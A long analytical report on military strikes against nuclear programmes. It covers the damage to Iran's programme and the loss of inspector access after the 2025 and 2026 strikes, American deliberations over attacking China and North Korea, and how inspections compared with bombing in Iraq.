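The 2026 strikes added much less to this damage. At Natanz the agency saw new damage to the entrances of a plant that was probably already out of action, and to other buildings with no nuclear function. Iran reported four times between early March and late April that the site of its working power reactor at Bushehr had been attacked. Satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* notes that after three months of war the agency had made no major changes to its assessment of Iran's nuclear programme.

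The second war may have done more harm to Iran's ability to turn uranium into a weapon. Albright's institute concluded in May 2026 that the strikes had wrecked important facilities and killed people central to that work, according to Vilches Arguello in *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. No inspector has confirmed this, and nobody can say how much expertise Iran has left.

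### The uranium that probably survived

On the day Israel attacked, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. This estimate is unusually reliable because inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of that uranium before the bombing. Iran also had 184.1 kilograms enriched up to 20 per cent and about 8,400 kilograms at lower levels, all as gas that centrifuges can use.

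People often say that Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is enough for ten bombs. That estimate comes from an IAEA yardstick of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, and the stock contains about 265 kilograms. The yardstick covers only the material, which Iran would still have to enrich further and build into weapons.

Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said in March 2026 that "a bit more than 200 kg" was probably in tunnels at Isfahan and that some was still at Natanz. The Isfahan material would be enough for nearly five bombs by the same measure. Albright's institute estimates that Isfahan holds 265 to 287 kilograms and thinks up to 80 kilograms could be at Fordow, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Both estimates rely on satellite images and on what inspectors knew before the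 attacks.

Iran had time to prepare. As the strikes began, it told the IAEA that it had already taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and materials and would explain them later, according to Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. Satellite images had earlier shown a truck carrying 18 containers into an Isfahan tunnel, and the IAEA believes the containers held highly enriched uranium, according to Particle News' *IAEA says most of Iran's 60% enriched uranium likely stored in Isfahan*.

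The gas is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so moving it would not require heavy equipment. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the stock at Isfahan through a narrow opening. The agencies watch the site constantly, so a large removal would be risky. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance in satellite images but could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

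If Iran can recover this uranium, it needs very few centrifuges to enrich it to weapon grade. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Making enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb takes more than 5,000 units starting from natural uranium, but only about 60 starting from uranium enriched to 60 per cent, provided the operator uses some 49 kilograms of the stock and leaves some of the uranium-235 unextracted. One of Iran's advanced IR-6 centrifuges does roughly five units a year, so a single cascade of 174 machines could do this last step in about four weeks. That is less than one per cent of the 22,000 centrifuges the attacks may have knocked out.

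Nobody outside Iran knows whether that many survived. Inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges since February 2021, more than four years before the bombing, so there is no reliable count of the machines Iran may have stored.

### The new plant at Isfahan

Iran told the IAEA about its new enrichment plant at Isfahan only the day before Israel attacked. Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnels as much of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Some news reports state as fact that the attackers hit the plant. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*, for example, describes images of collapsed roofs there and says Iran cancelled the inspection planned for 13 June.

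Parts of this account conflict with the IAEA's own report, in which the agency says that it cancelled the visit and does not know precisely where the plant is. Photographs of damaged roofs at Isfahan therefore cannot show whether the plant was hit. The claim that it was hit comes from Iran, which told the agency in February 2026 that both the plant and the tunnel complex had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". The agency asked to visit to confirm this and offered to begin by examining the design documents in Tehran, but it was still waiting in November.

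Experts also disagree about the tunnels. The Reuters article in The Korea Times describes them as apparently "largely unscathed", while the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* calls the complex heavily damaged. Both could be right if bombs blocked the entrances without reaching the chambers. The plant could be anything from an empty hall to a room with centrifuges ready to run. It is the most worrying of the unknown sites because Iran might be able to enrich the stored uranium without taking it out of the mountain.

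The institute also points to Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran began building a protected centrifuge plant after the 2020 explosion at Natanz. It says Iran could use the complex to rebuild everything from centrifuge parts production to enrichment.

### How long was the delay?

Estimates of the delay range from a few months to many years. The American and Israeli governments made the best-known ones within three weeks of the 2025 bombing.

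| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary assessment | 24 June 2025 | A few months |
| John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA | 25 June 2025 | Years to rebuild several key facilities |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June 2025 | Many years |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | Late June 2025 | Some enrichment possible within months |
| US Defense Department spokesman | 2 July 2025 | One to two years, probably closer to two |

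The leaked assessment was preliminary and made with low confidence. The later American statements drew on more intelligence, but Trump had already announced that the attacks "obliterated" the programme, and officials who contradicted him would have faced consequences. Israel's commission was assessing its own country's operation. Grossi had less of a stake in the answer, although he wanted his inspectors back in Iran.

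The estimates also measure different things. Grossi was talking about how soon Iran could have a few cascades spinning, and Ratcliffe about how long it would take to rebuild large plants, so they could both be right. None of the figures measures a delay to an Iranian bomb, since there is no public evidence that Iran's leaders had decided to build one.

Iran has now gone almost 18 months without any known enrichment. This is longer than the most pessimistic estimates implied, but it does not disprove them. Iran may have been able to restart within months and chosen not to, since a working plant would invite another attack. Iranian officials, however, attribute the halt to damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

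The attacks have delayed industrial enrichment by at least 18 months if Iran has no secret plant, and probably by several years if it means to replace everything it lost. The delay to a first bomb could be much shorter. Natanz and Fordow were no longer bottlenecks like al-Kibar, because Iran had already stored enough of their enriched uranium for several weapons. The main obstacles to a bomb may be recovering that uranium unseen and building a weapon after losing so many specialists.

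The independent experts whom Ynet surveyed in August 2026 agreed that the attacks had slowed the programme without ending it. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations was more sceptical than most and said, "The capability is largely still there."

### What the inspectors lost

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected sites in Iran almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so inspectors could not follow up suspicions at undeclared sites. But they still visited the enrichment plants and measured the stockpile, and would probably have noticed quickly if a large amount of 60 per cent uranium had disappeared.

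The IAEA stopped its work when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo that September on procedures for resuming inspections, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to Grossi's statement to the agency's board (IAEA, 2025). Iran still kept them away from the bombed ones. When the board passed a resolution criticising Iran on 20 November, Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

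The 2026 war then ended most of the access the agency had recovered. Since 28 February inspectors have been able to visit only the power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. Iran refused requests to inspect a research reactor and laboratories in Tehran, even though the 2025 bombing had missed them. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

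Iran says inspections are unsafe and legally untenable while the United States threatens to attack again. The European Union replied in September 2026, in a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, that no technical reason prevents inspectors from returning. Iran also suspects the agency of helping its attackers. Israel bombed a day after the board's finding in June 2025, and the 2026 war started a day after Grossi reported unexplained activity at the damaged sites. This timing makes the accusation more persuasive in Tehran, though it does not show that the agency colluded in either attack. An American offer of $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work also made the accusation more persuasive there.

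On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Members of Iran's parliament responded by debating a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Withdrawal would end Iran's legal obligation to admit inspectors, which it currently evades but has not renounced.

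### Deaths, oil and political costs

Iran's government put its dead from the 2025 campaign at about 1,060, and Iranian missiles killed around 30 people in Israel. Israel's ambassador to France said the attacks on Iran killed at least 14 nuclear scientists and engineers. The dead included Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived the 2010 attempt on his life, and the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi. Killing so many specialists in less than two weeks should harm the nuclear program more than killing five over a decade, because fewer colleagues are left to take over. But outsiders don't know what the dead had written down or whom they had trained.

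The 2026 war has killed at least 8,000 people, according to The New Arab, which gives no source for the figure. The dead include American soldiers. Iran has also struck targets, including data centres, in Gulf states that host American forces. In early June, during a supposed ceasefire, a drone attack on Kuwait's main airport killed one person and wounded dozens.

Iran did not close the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, but in 2026 it made control of the strait its main source of leverage. It demands that ships follow a designated route and coordinate with its forces, and it has reported many vessels hitting mines. According to the Revolutionary Guards, mines damaged two tankers on 29 November, one carrying more than two million barrels of crude oil. The closure is incomplete because the American navy escorts some ships through, but tracking agencies had counted 106 incidents by late November. Fuel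 prices rose even in places far from the region.

Al-Sharif puts the direct cost of the war to the United States at $48.3 billion by November, not including repairs to bases. He cites an International Monetary Fund forecast that Iran's economy will shrink by 7.6 per cent in 2026. He thinks the blockade has strengthened Iranian hard-liners, who can cite it as proof that negotiating with Washington is useless. Republicans lost ground in the US midterm elections, and Dmitry Suslov, a Russian analyst quoted in Expert, believes voters were rejecting the war. He says Vance has openly opposed it since the elections. Other issues also affect how people vote, and Suslov offers no polling that isolates the effect of the war.

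The difference in harm between the two campaigns probably has much to do with their aims. In June 2025 the attackers concentrated on nuclear and military targets and stopped after 12 days, and Iran could respond with a limited strike on a base it had warned. In February 2026 the attackers killed Iran's head of state, and a government that believes it is fighting for survival has much less reason to hold back.

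### No known enrichment, and much less knowledge

Supporters of the attacks can point to a large and fairly certain gain. Iran is not known to have produced any uranium enriched to 60 per cent since the attacks began. In November 2024 it had announced that it would quadruple its monthly production, and at that pace it would by now have enough for many more bombs, spread over more sites. Inspectors had documented the stockpile's growth for years, but inspections and reprimands had not stopped it.

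On this view the loss of inspectors also matters less than it seems. The United States and Israel watch the tunnels at Isfahan, and in 2025 and 2026 they showed that they know a great deal about Iran's programme. If Iran tries to dig out the uranium or start a new plant, they can bomb again.

This argument's weakness is that it depends on the attackers detecting the attempt in time. Satellites cannot measure what a truck is carrying, and a hall with 174 centrifuges is easy to hide. Syria kept its uranium hidden for almost 19 years after the 2007 raid, and the uranium stock that matters in Iran would fit in a few dozen cylinders. The attackers must also stay ready to strike indefinitely, and Iran can now respond to each strike by making the strait more dangerous.

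Iran's intentions are also harder to judge. Ali Khamenei had declared nuclear weapons forbidden on religious grounds. Sceptics gave that ruling little weight, but American intelligence believed that a bomb would need his authorisation and had concluded that he had not given it. His son and successor took power after two bombing campaigns, the second of which killed Khamenei. He might decide that only a bomb would prevent a third campaign, or that any move towards a bomb would provoke one. Iran has not resumed enrichment, but this fits either view, since a government secretly planning to build a bomb quickly would also leave the known plants in ruins.

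The halt in enrichment therefore shows that the attacks did damage, but it is poor evidence that they made Iran less dangerous. How poor depends mostly on what has happened to the 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. If inspectors could count the cylinders and seal them, the attackers' case would be much stronger, because Iran would have lost its plants without keeping a hidden supply of material for a quick route to a bomb. If some cylinders were missing, the bombing would have caused inspectors to lose track of uranium they used to measure regularly.

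On 27 October 2026, Grossi suggested to the Security Council that Iran and the agency return to the Cairo procedures and proceed in small steps. Iran replied in a letter of 3 November that American threats of further attacks, especially on its nuclear facilities, had removed the conditions for normal inspections.

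## Why did states decide against attacking China and North Korea?

The United States planned attacks on nuclear sites in China in 1963 and in North Korea in 1994, but carried out neither. It decided against attacking China mainly because officials came to think that a Chinese bomb would do less harm than an attack, and because the Soviet Union would not help. It came closer to war with North Korea, but a strike might have led to an artillery bombardment of Seoul, and North Korea agreed to negotiate just as the United States was about to send more troops. The Soviet Union also talked about bombing China's nuclear sites in 1969, though it may have been bluffing. Lists of completed attacks omit these cases, even though governments thought as carefully in some of them as in any others about what such an attack would achieve.

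### The plans against China

According to one of his advisers, John F. Kennedy thought China's first nuclear test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, claimed in 1988 that the White House had only talked about preventing it. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified records to show that officials also did a good deal of planning, and that Bundy was at the centre of it.

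In early 1963 the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, how the United States might force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. Their list included a naval blockade, air strikes, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. It also included sabotage by the Chinese Nationalists, who governed Taiwan after losing the civil war in 1949. But Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called open force "unrealistic". China might sign a treaty under pressure and then break it, and an attack by the United States alone could easily escalate. He thought if the Soviet Union cooperated, China might surrender quickly and a wider war might be avoided.

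Kennedy hoped to get Soviet cooperation. Moscow had quarrelled with Beijing and stopped helping its nuclear programme. A Pentagon paper proposed joint American and Soviet steps, beginning with political persuasion and ending with air strikes. In June 1963 William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, told a White House meeting that the two powers could handle China "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". The remark stayed secret for decades, until *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) published it.

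That July Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant bombing. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", since countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He may have believed this, but he also had a political reason to refuse. If news had leaked that he was plotting with Washington against another communist state, he would have lost credibility with communist parties everywhere.

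Taiwan was much keener. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, Chiang Kai-shek, asked the Americans for aircraft and technical help to land commandos at Chinese nuclear sites. Kennedy doubted that 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He didn't want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles that he had approved in 1961. The two governments still set up a group to study the idea. In December the US Joint Chiefs finished a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed many sorties, which is probably why they also suggested looking at a nuclear attack.

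### What would a Chinese bomb change?

Until late 1963 nobody had examined whether the benefits of an attack would justify its risks. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, first studied what China could do with a bomb. He expected very little to change. American forces could devastate China, but China could not reach the United States, so it would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless it was under serious attack. A test might frighten China's neighbours into accommodating it, but he thought the United States could counter this by reassuring them.

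In April 1964, Robert Johnson estimated in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964) that an attack would stop production for four or five years at best. By then China would have rebuilt, and the United States would have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. A longer delay would require destroying China's research laboratories and probably killing its scientists, but a laboratory may look like any other building from the air.

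He also doubted that the United States could find all the production sites. If bombers missed some and China went on to make weapons, the attack would have hurt the United States politically without stopping the program. A team of 100 saboteurs from Taiwan might overpower the guards at one site and damage it before being killed, but China would then tighten security everywhere else, so the raiders would have to hit several sites almost at once. China might retaliate against Taiwan, and the United States would then have to choose between a bigger war and abandoning an ally that had just fought on its behalf.

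Robert Johnson considered whether the United States could present an attack as the enforcement of a ban. It would first negotiate agreements that denied new countries the right to build nuclear weapons, then use force against a country that built them anyway. He thought this would fail. France was unlikely to join, and without France the Soviet Union probably wouldn't either. China could stay out. None of the proposed agreements provided for sanctions, and adding economic sanctions would strengthen the presumption against military ones. If the restrictions applied only to countries without nuclear weapons, people would see an attack as an attempt by a white power to keep non-white nations permanently weak.

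He correctly expected China to test a bomb before anyone could finish negotiating such agreements. In late 1963, Secretary of State Dean Rusk had said that China accounted for 95 per cent of American interest in a non-proliferation agreement. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, it defined China as one of the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

Some officials thought Robert Johnson was too relaxed about a Chinese bomb. Bundy expected much greater political consequences and complained that a summary of Robert Johnson's work "defused the issue too much". A Pentagon office warned in October 1964 that by 1980 any serious conflict with China could mean 100 million American deaths. George Rathjens, of the arms control agency, argued that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. He also thought Robert Johnson had given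 too little weight to how an attack would affect other countries that might want a bomb.

The warnings about American deaths and ruined cities concerned a future in which China could strike the United States. Robert Johnson had considered that future and concluded that the United States could still do China far more damage than it suffered. Rathjens's point about other countries was harder to answer, because Johnson himself had accepted that destroying China's plants would remove an immediate reason for India, and possibly Japan, to build a bomb.

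### The decision of September 1964

Lyndon Johnson inherited these plans when he became president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. Bundy may still have wanted to pursue them. He wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, but Burr and Richelson think he may only have been asking for more analysis.

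By late summer satellite photographs showed a tower at Lop Nor, a remote site in western China where a test seemed to be coming. On 15 September Bundy had lunch with Rusk, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and John McCone, the director of the CIA. They needed more photographs of the site, according to McCone (1964), *Memorandum for the Record*. They decided it was better to let China test than to attack unprovoked and without allies. They would reconsider if China started a war, and would ask Moscow once more about joint action. The president agreed the same day.

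Ten days later, as Burr and Richelson recount, Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who dismissed a Chinese bomb as unimportant to either superpower and showed no interest in joint action. This effectively settled the matter. The president was campaigning as the peace candidate and trying to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China. He would probably have rejected a strike even without an election, since he kept avoiding a direct clash with China after he won.

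China exploded its bomb on 16 October. The day before, CIA scientists had predicted a test within six to eight months. Radioactive debris from the explosion showed that the bomb contained enriched uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium. They had mistaken a uranium-processing plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The uranium came from Lanzhou, where American officials thought the enrichment building was less than half the size needed. Taiwan's intelligence service had reported in 1963 that Lanzhou was active, but apparently nobody in Washington believed it.

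These mistakes would have undermined several of the plans. Saboteurs sent only to Baotou would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou running. Bombers could have destroyed that plant too, since it was on the list of targets. But it had produced weapon-grade uranium by January 1964, and China was making parts for the bomb by April. An attack that summer might therefore have reduced the number of later Chinese bombs without preventing the first test.

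### Did Moscow mean to attack in 1969?

Five years later the Soviet Union asked the United States about a possible attack on China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969, and they fought again along the border that summer. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. In September Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB, hinted in a London newspaper that the Soviet Union might attack China.

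The United States did not encourage the Soviet Union to attack China. The director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out other communist governments about a strike, and a senior State Department official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned by a major war between the Soviet Union and China. Richard Nixon's private views are less certain. Burr and Richelson mention one historian's argument that he seriously considered tacitly supporting the Soviet Union.

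Fuhrmann lists the episode among serious plans for an attack, but Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow intended one. Such open inquiries were poorly suited to preparing a surprise attack and more likely to frighten China. If that was their purpose, they may have worked, because the two governments opened border talks in October. But a state planning an attack would also have wanted to know what Washington would do. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and could deliver some nuclear weapons, so Soviet bombers would have had to find those weapons as well as the plants that made them.

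### Yongbyon, 1994

The North Korean crisis began after IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in the country's account of its plutonium and asked for special inspections. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it started unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

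William Perry, the defence secretary, had his staff prepare a plan to hit Yongbyon with precision weapons. They were confident they could destroy the reactor and the reprocessing plant without spreading much radioactive material. The bombing itself looked fairly easy. George W. Bush later saw a strike on Syria the same way.

They worried much more about what North Korea might do next. Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border, and a large part of it was within range of North Korean artillery. In March 1994 a North Korean negotiator threatened to turn the city into a "sea of fire". In May military commanders told Bill Clinton that a new Korean war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first three months. These estimates left out civilians and were for a full-scale war, which might or might not have followed an attack on Yongbyon.

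An attack might also have missed some of North Korea's plutonium. American intelligence suspected that the country had already separated enough plutonium from earlier fuel for one or two bombs, but did not know where it was.

According to Fuhrmann, South Korea's government seriously considered raiding Yongbyon in 1991. By 1994 its president, Kim Young-sam, opposed an American raid. He later said he had told Clinton that South Korean soldiers would not fight in a war the United States started. His account is the only evidence for this, but he had an obvious reason to object, since his country would have suffered most of the casualties. The United States would probably have needed South Korea's cooperation.

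Perry wanted to try UN sanctions before bombing, and to send extra troops in case North Korea treated sanctions as an act of war, as it had said it would. Sending troops was risky too, because North Korea might have seen the reinforcements as preparation for an invasion and attacked before they arrived. On 16 June Clinton and his advisers were discussing how many troops to send when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. He had gone there as a private citizen to meet North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, who was willing to freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay while the two governments talked. Carter announced this on CNN before the White House had agreed to anything. The talks led to the Agreed Framework that October.

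### After the nuclear tests

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 and five more by September 2017. An attacker could have concentrated on one site in 1994, but now it would also have to find warheads and mobile missiles, and any it missed could destroy a city in South Korea or Japan. Robert Johnson described the same problem in 1964, writing that once China had a stockpile, the United States could be reasonably sure of destroying it only by also attacking China's airfields and missile sites. He therefore thought that if the United States attacked at all, it should do so early.

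The tests made an attack much more dangerous, but some officials still considered one. In 2017, when North Korea was testing missiles that could reach the United States, members of Donald Trump's administration discussed a limited strike. Trump instead met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, the following year.

### Which reasons counted most?

The danger of retaliation mattered in both American decisions, although Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that it generally deters attackers. Both countries could have retaliated without nuclear weapons. China could have attacked Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and North Korea could have shelled Seoul. By contrast, Iraq in 1981 was tied down by its war with Iran, and Syria in 2007 could do Israel much less harm without risking its own government. The danger of retaliation did not rule out an attack, however, since Perry was prepared to risk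 a war.

Poor intelligence and the likelihood of rebuilding reduced what an attack could gain. Robert Johnson argued that a delay of four or five years would be worthwhile only if the United States used the time to change the situation in Asia, and he could not think of much that it would do. His argument depended heavily on his judgement that a Chinese bomb would be tolerable. If the bomb had looked catastrophic, even a short delay might have seemed worth the risk.

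Allies did not always urge restraint. After China's 1964 nuclear test, Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack on the mainland's nuclear sites, even though Taiwan faced the greatest danger of Chinese retaliation. He still hoped to retake the mainland, and a Chinese bomb threatened to end that hope. South Korea had nothing similar to gain from a war in 1994.

The two cases differ most in the alternatives to attack that the United States had. In 1964 it had no diplomatic relations with China and no bargain to offer that might have stopped the test, so it relied on deterrence. In 1994 North Korea wanted something from Washington and was willing to stop work at a site that inspectors could monitor. Without Carter's visit, US officials might have ended up at war despite their casualty estimates.

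### What hindsight shows

China's bomb did not bring the disaster Kennedy feared. On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has not used them since. Apart from Taiwan, its neighbours did not panic. Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. They also suggest that the bomb may have helped relations with the United States improve sooner under Nixon, which would have been much harder after an American raid.

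China's bomb did contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly with China in mind, and Pakistan then built a bomb to match India's, with China's help. This supports Rathjens's objection that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to proliferation. It is much less clear that an attack would have prevented any of this, because India would still have had a hostile neighbour rebuilding its nuclear programme.

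Restraint is harder to defend in North Korea's case, because it later built nuclear weapons. Bombing Yongbyon in 1994 would probably have destroyed the reactor and might have buried the fuel rods and the plutonium in them, perhaps delaying North Korea's first test by years. But North Korea might have kept the plutonium it was suspected of hiding, and it later learned to enrich uranium as well. An attack would also have given its leaders a stronger reason to want a bomb.

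North Korea's response to a raid is just as uncertain as the delay the raid would have caused. Kim Il Sung might have let it pass, as Assad did in 2007, or he might have started the war that the generals described to Clinton. Nobody in Washington could rule out that war, which would have killed people in Seoul.

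## How did supervised destruction compare with bombing in Iraq and Syria?

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors destroyed far more of Iraq's banned weapons than six weeks of bombing had. They also uncovered a nuclear programme, most of which the war's planners had not known about. Iraq let them in only because it had lost a war and feared another. In 2013 the threat of an American attack likewise persuaded Syria to surrender about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, although it hid part of its programme and kept using poison gas. Outsiders can also lose knowledge of a country's weapons when bombing replaces inspection. Inspectors left Iraq just before American and British air strikes in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded to remove weapons that no longer existed.

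### Two nuclear targets and 21 facilities

When the air war began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, the research centre at Tuwaitha and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. By the ceasefire six weeks later, it contained eight. The Defense Intelligence Agency considered five of them destroyed, two damaged and one still working. But by the end of October, inspectors had found 21 nuclear facilities. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) concludes that the bombing no more than "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a bomb.

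Aircraft destroyed a uranium enrichment plant at Ash Sharqat that was 85 per cent complete, but only by luck, because they attacked it as a suspected missile site. Planners added Al Atheer, where Iraq was designing the bomb itself, to the target list only in the last days of the war. Aircraft never attacked Furat, another nuclear site, because planners took it for an ordinary industrial plant, according to a Pentagon spokesman in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

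After losing Osirak, Iraq had prepared for another attack by spreading its enrichment work among concealed sites. When the bombing started, Iraqis moved nuclear fuel and important machinery from the known buildings into nearby fields, so bombs that hit the right buildings could still miss the fuel and equipment. The survey attributes the problem to poor intelligence and a failure to think through what Iraq might do to protect the programmes it valued most.

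"Inconvenienced" probably understates the bombing's effect. In 1990 Iraq had begun its crash programme to make one bomb from safeguarded reactor fuel, and it kept the programme secret until two years after the survey appeared. The IAEA reported in 1995 that Iraq never diverted the fuel because the war had damaged the installations it needed. So the bombing blocked Iraq's quickest route to a bomb, though the planners did not know Iraq had started on it.

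Bombing also had mixed results against missiles and chemical weapons. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile missile launchers, but nobody has confirmed any of these, and Iraq later declared only 19 launchers to the UN. Bombing heavily damaged the known chemical weapons factories, but very large stocks survived, and by the end of 1992 Iraq had admitted to 150,000 chemical munitions. Iraq had not used them in the war, and according to the survey, fear of retaliation explains this better than the bombing does.

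### How Resolution 687 worked

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire in *Resolution 687* (1991). The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. According to a legal study by Marauhn (1992), the Council had never before dealt with the development and stockpiling of particular kinds of weapons.

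The UN Security Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to handle chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. Unlike ordinary safeguards inspectors, these teams could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, remove documents and fly their own helicopters. The United States lent them a U-2 spy plane. Iraq also had a reason to cooperate, since it could not freely sell its oil until the Council agreed it had disarmed.

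Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, listed nearly 10,000 nerve-gas warheads and 1,000 tons of nerve and mustard gas. Iraq denied having a nuclear weapons programme or any biological weapons. Inspectors could compare such claims with what they saw and with edited intelligence from governments. One of the IAEA team's main jobs was to secure the highly enriched reactor fuel because, according to former member Leslie Thorne, the team feared that Iraq had hidden it after the bombing began. By early 1994 the agency had shipped all of the fuel out of the country.

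Finding the enrichment equipment was harder. Iraq had stripped it out of Tuwaitha and a plant at Tarmiya, and in June 1991 a team led by the American inspector David Kay went looking for it. Iraq refused to let the team into a site at Abu Ghraib. At Falluja, soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries carrying the equipment away. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium. It still would not admit what Al Atheer was for or where Iraq had done its centrifuge work, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

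That September, Kay's team searched buildings in Baghdad without warning and found secret progress reports on the bomb. Iraqi officials took some papers back, then held the inspectors in a car park for four days when they refused to surrender others. The documents proved that Iraq was designing an implosion weapon and linking it to a missile project. Davis and Kay later estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that one enrichment factory would have given Iraq enough material for a bomb in 18 to 30 months, which is faster than most later estimates. They also put the workforce at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, and the programme's value at $5 billion to $10 billion over a decade. They published these totals long before Jafar and Hamza gave similar ones, so the figures look more credible than Hamza's reputation would suggest.

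### What the inspectors destroyed

Inspectors usually made Iraq do the demolition while they watched. The Pentagon had described Al Atheer as "neutralized" by wartime bombing, but Iraqi crews blew up its main buildings in 1992 under IAEA supervision. Destroying Iraq's declared chemical weapons took two years and about 100 experts from 23 countries.

The table compares the air war with the inspections. Most of the numbers come from a summary by UNSCOM (1998), but the count of demolished nuclear buildings comes from the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group.

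| Programme | Air war, January–February 1991 | Inspections, 1991–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Eight sites identified by the end of the war, five of them judged destroyed | 21 facilities found by October 1991; 16 buildings demolished; highly enriched uranium removed |
| Missiles | About 80 mobile launchers claimed, none confirmed | 48 operational missiles destroyed; all 19 declared mobile launchers accounted for |
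| Chemical | Known factories heavily damaged; large stocks survived | 38,537 munitions, 690 tonnes of agent and over 3,000 tonnes of ingredients destroyed |
| Biological | Laboratories and suspected bunkers hit; main factory unknown | Main factory, Al-Hakam, demolished |

Other counts are higher. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Chemical Weapons Program Profile* gives more than 88,000 chemical munitions, including those the inspectors made unusable without destroying them. The comparison also favours the inspectors in that they had seven years, while the bombers had six weeks. But more time alone would not have helped the bombers much, since they could not attack factories they did not know about.

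The inspectors missed things too. For four years Iraq hid from them that it had made biological weapons. UNSCOM became suspicious because Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents. The next month Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal defected, and Iraqi officials, apparently afraid of what he would reveal, led inspectors to a farm full of weapons documents. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins. Its biological weapons plant at Al-Hakam, which it had passed off as an animal feed plant, had been standing since before the war.

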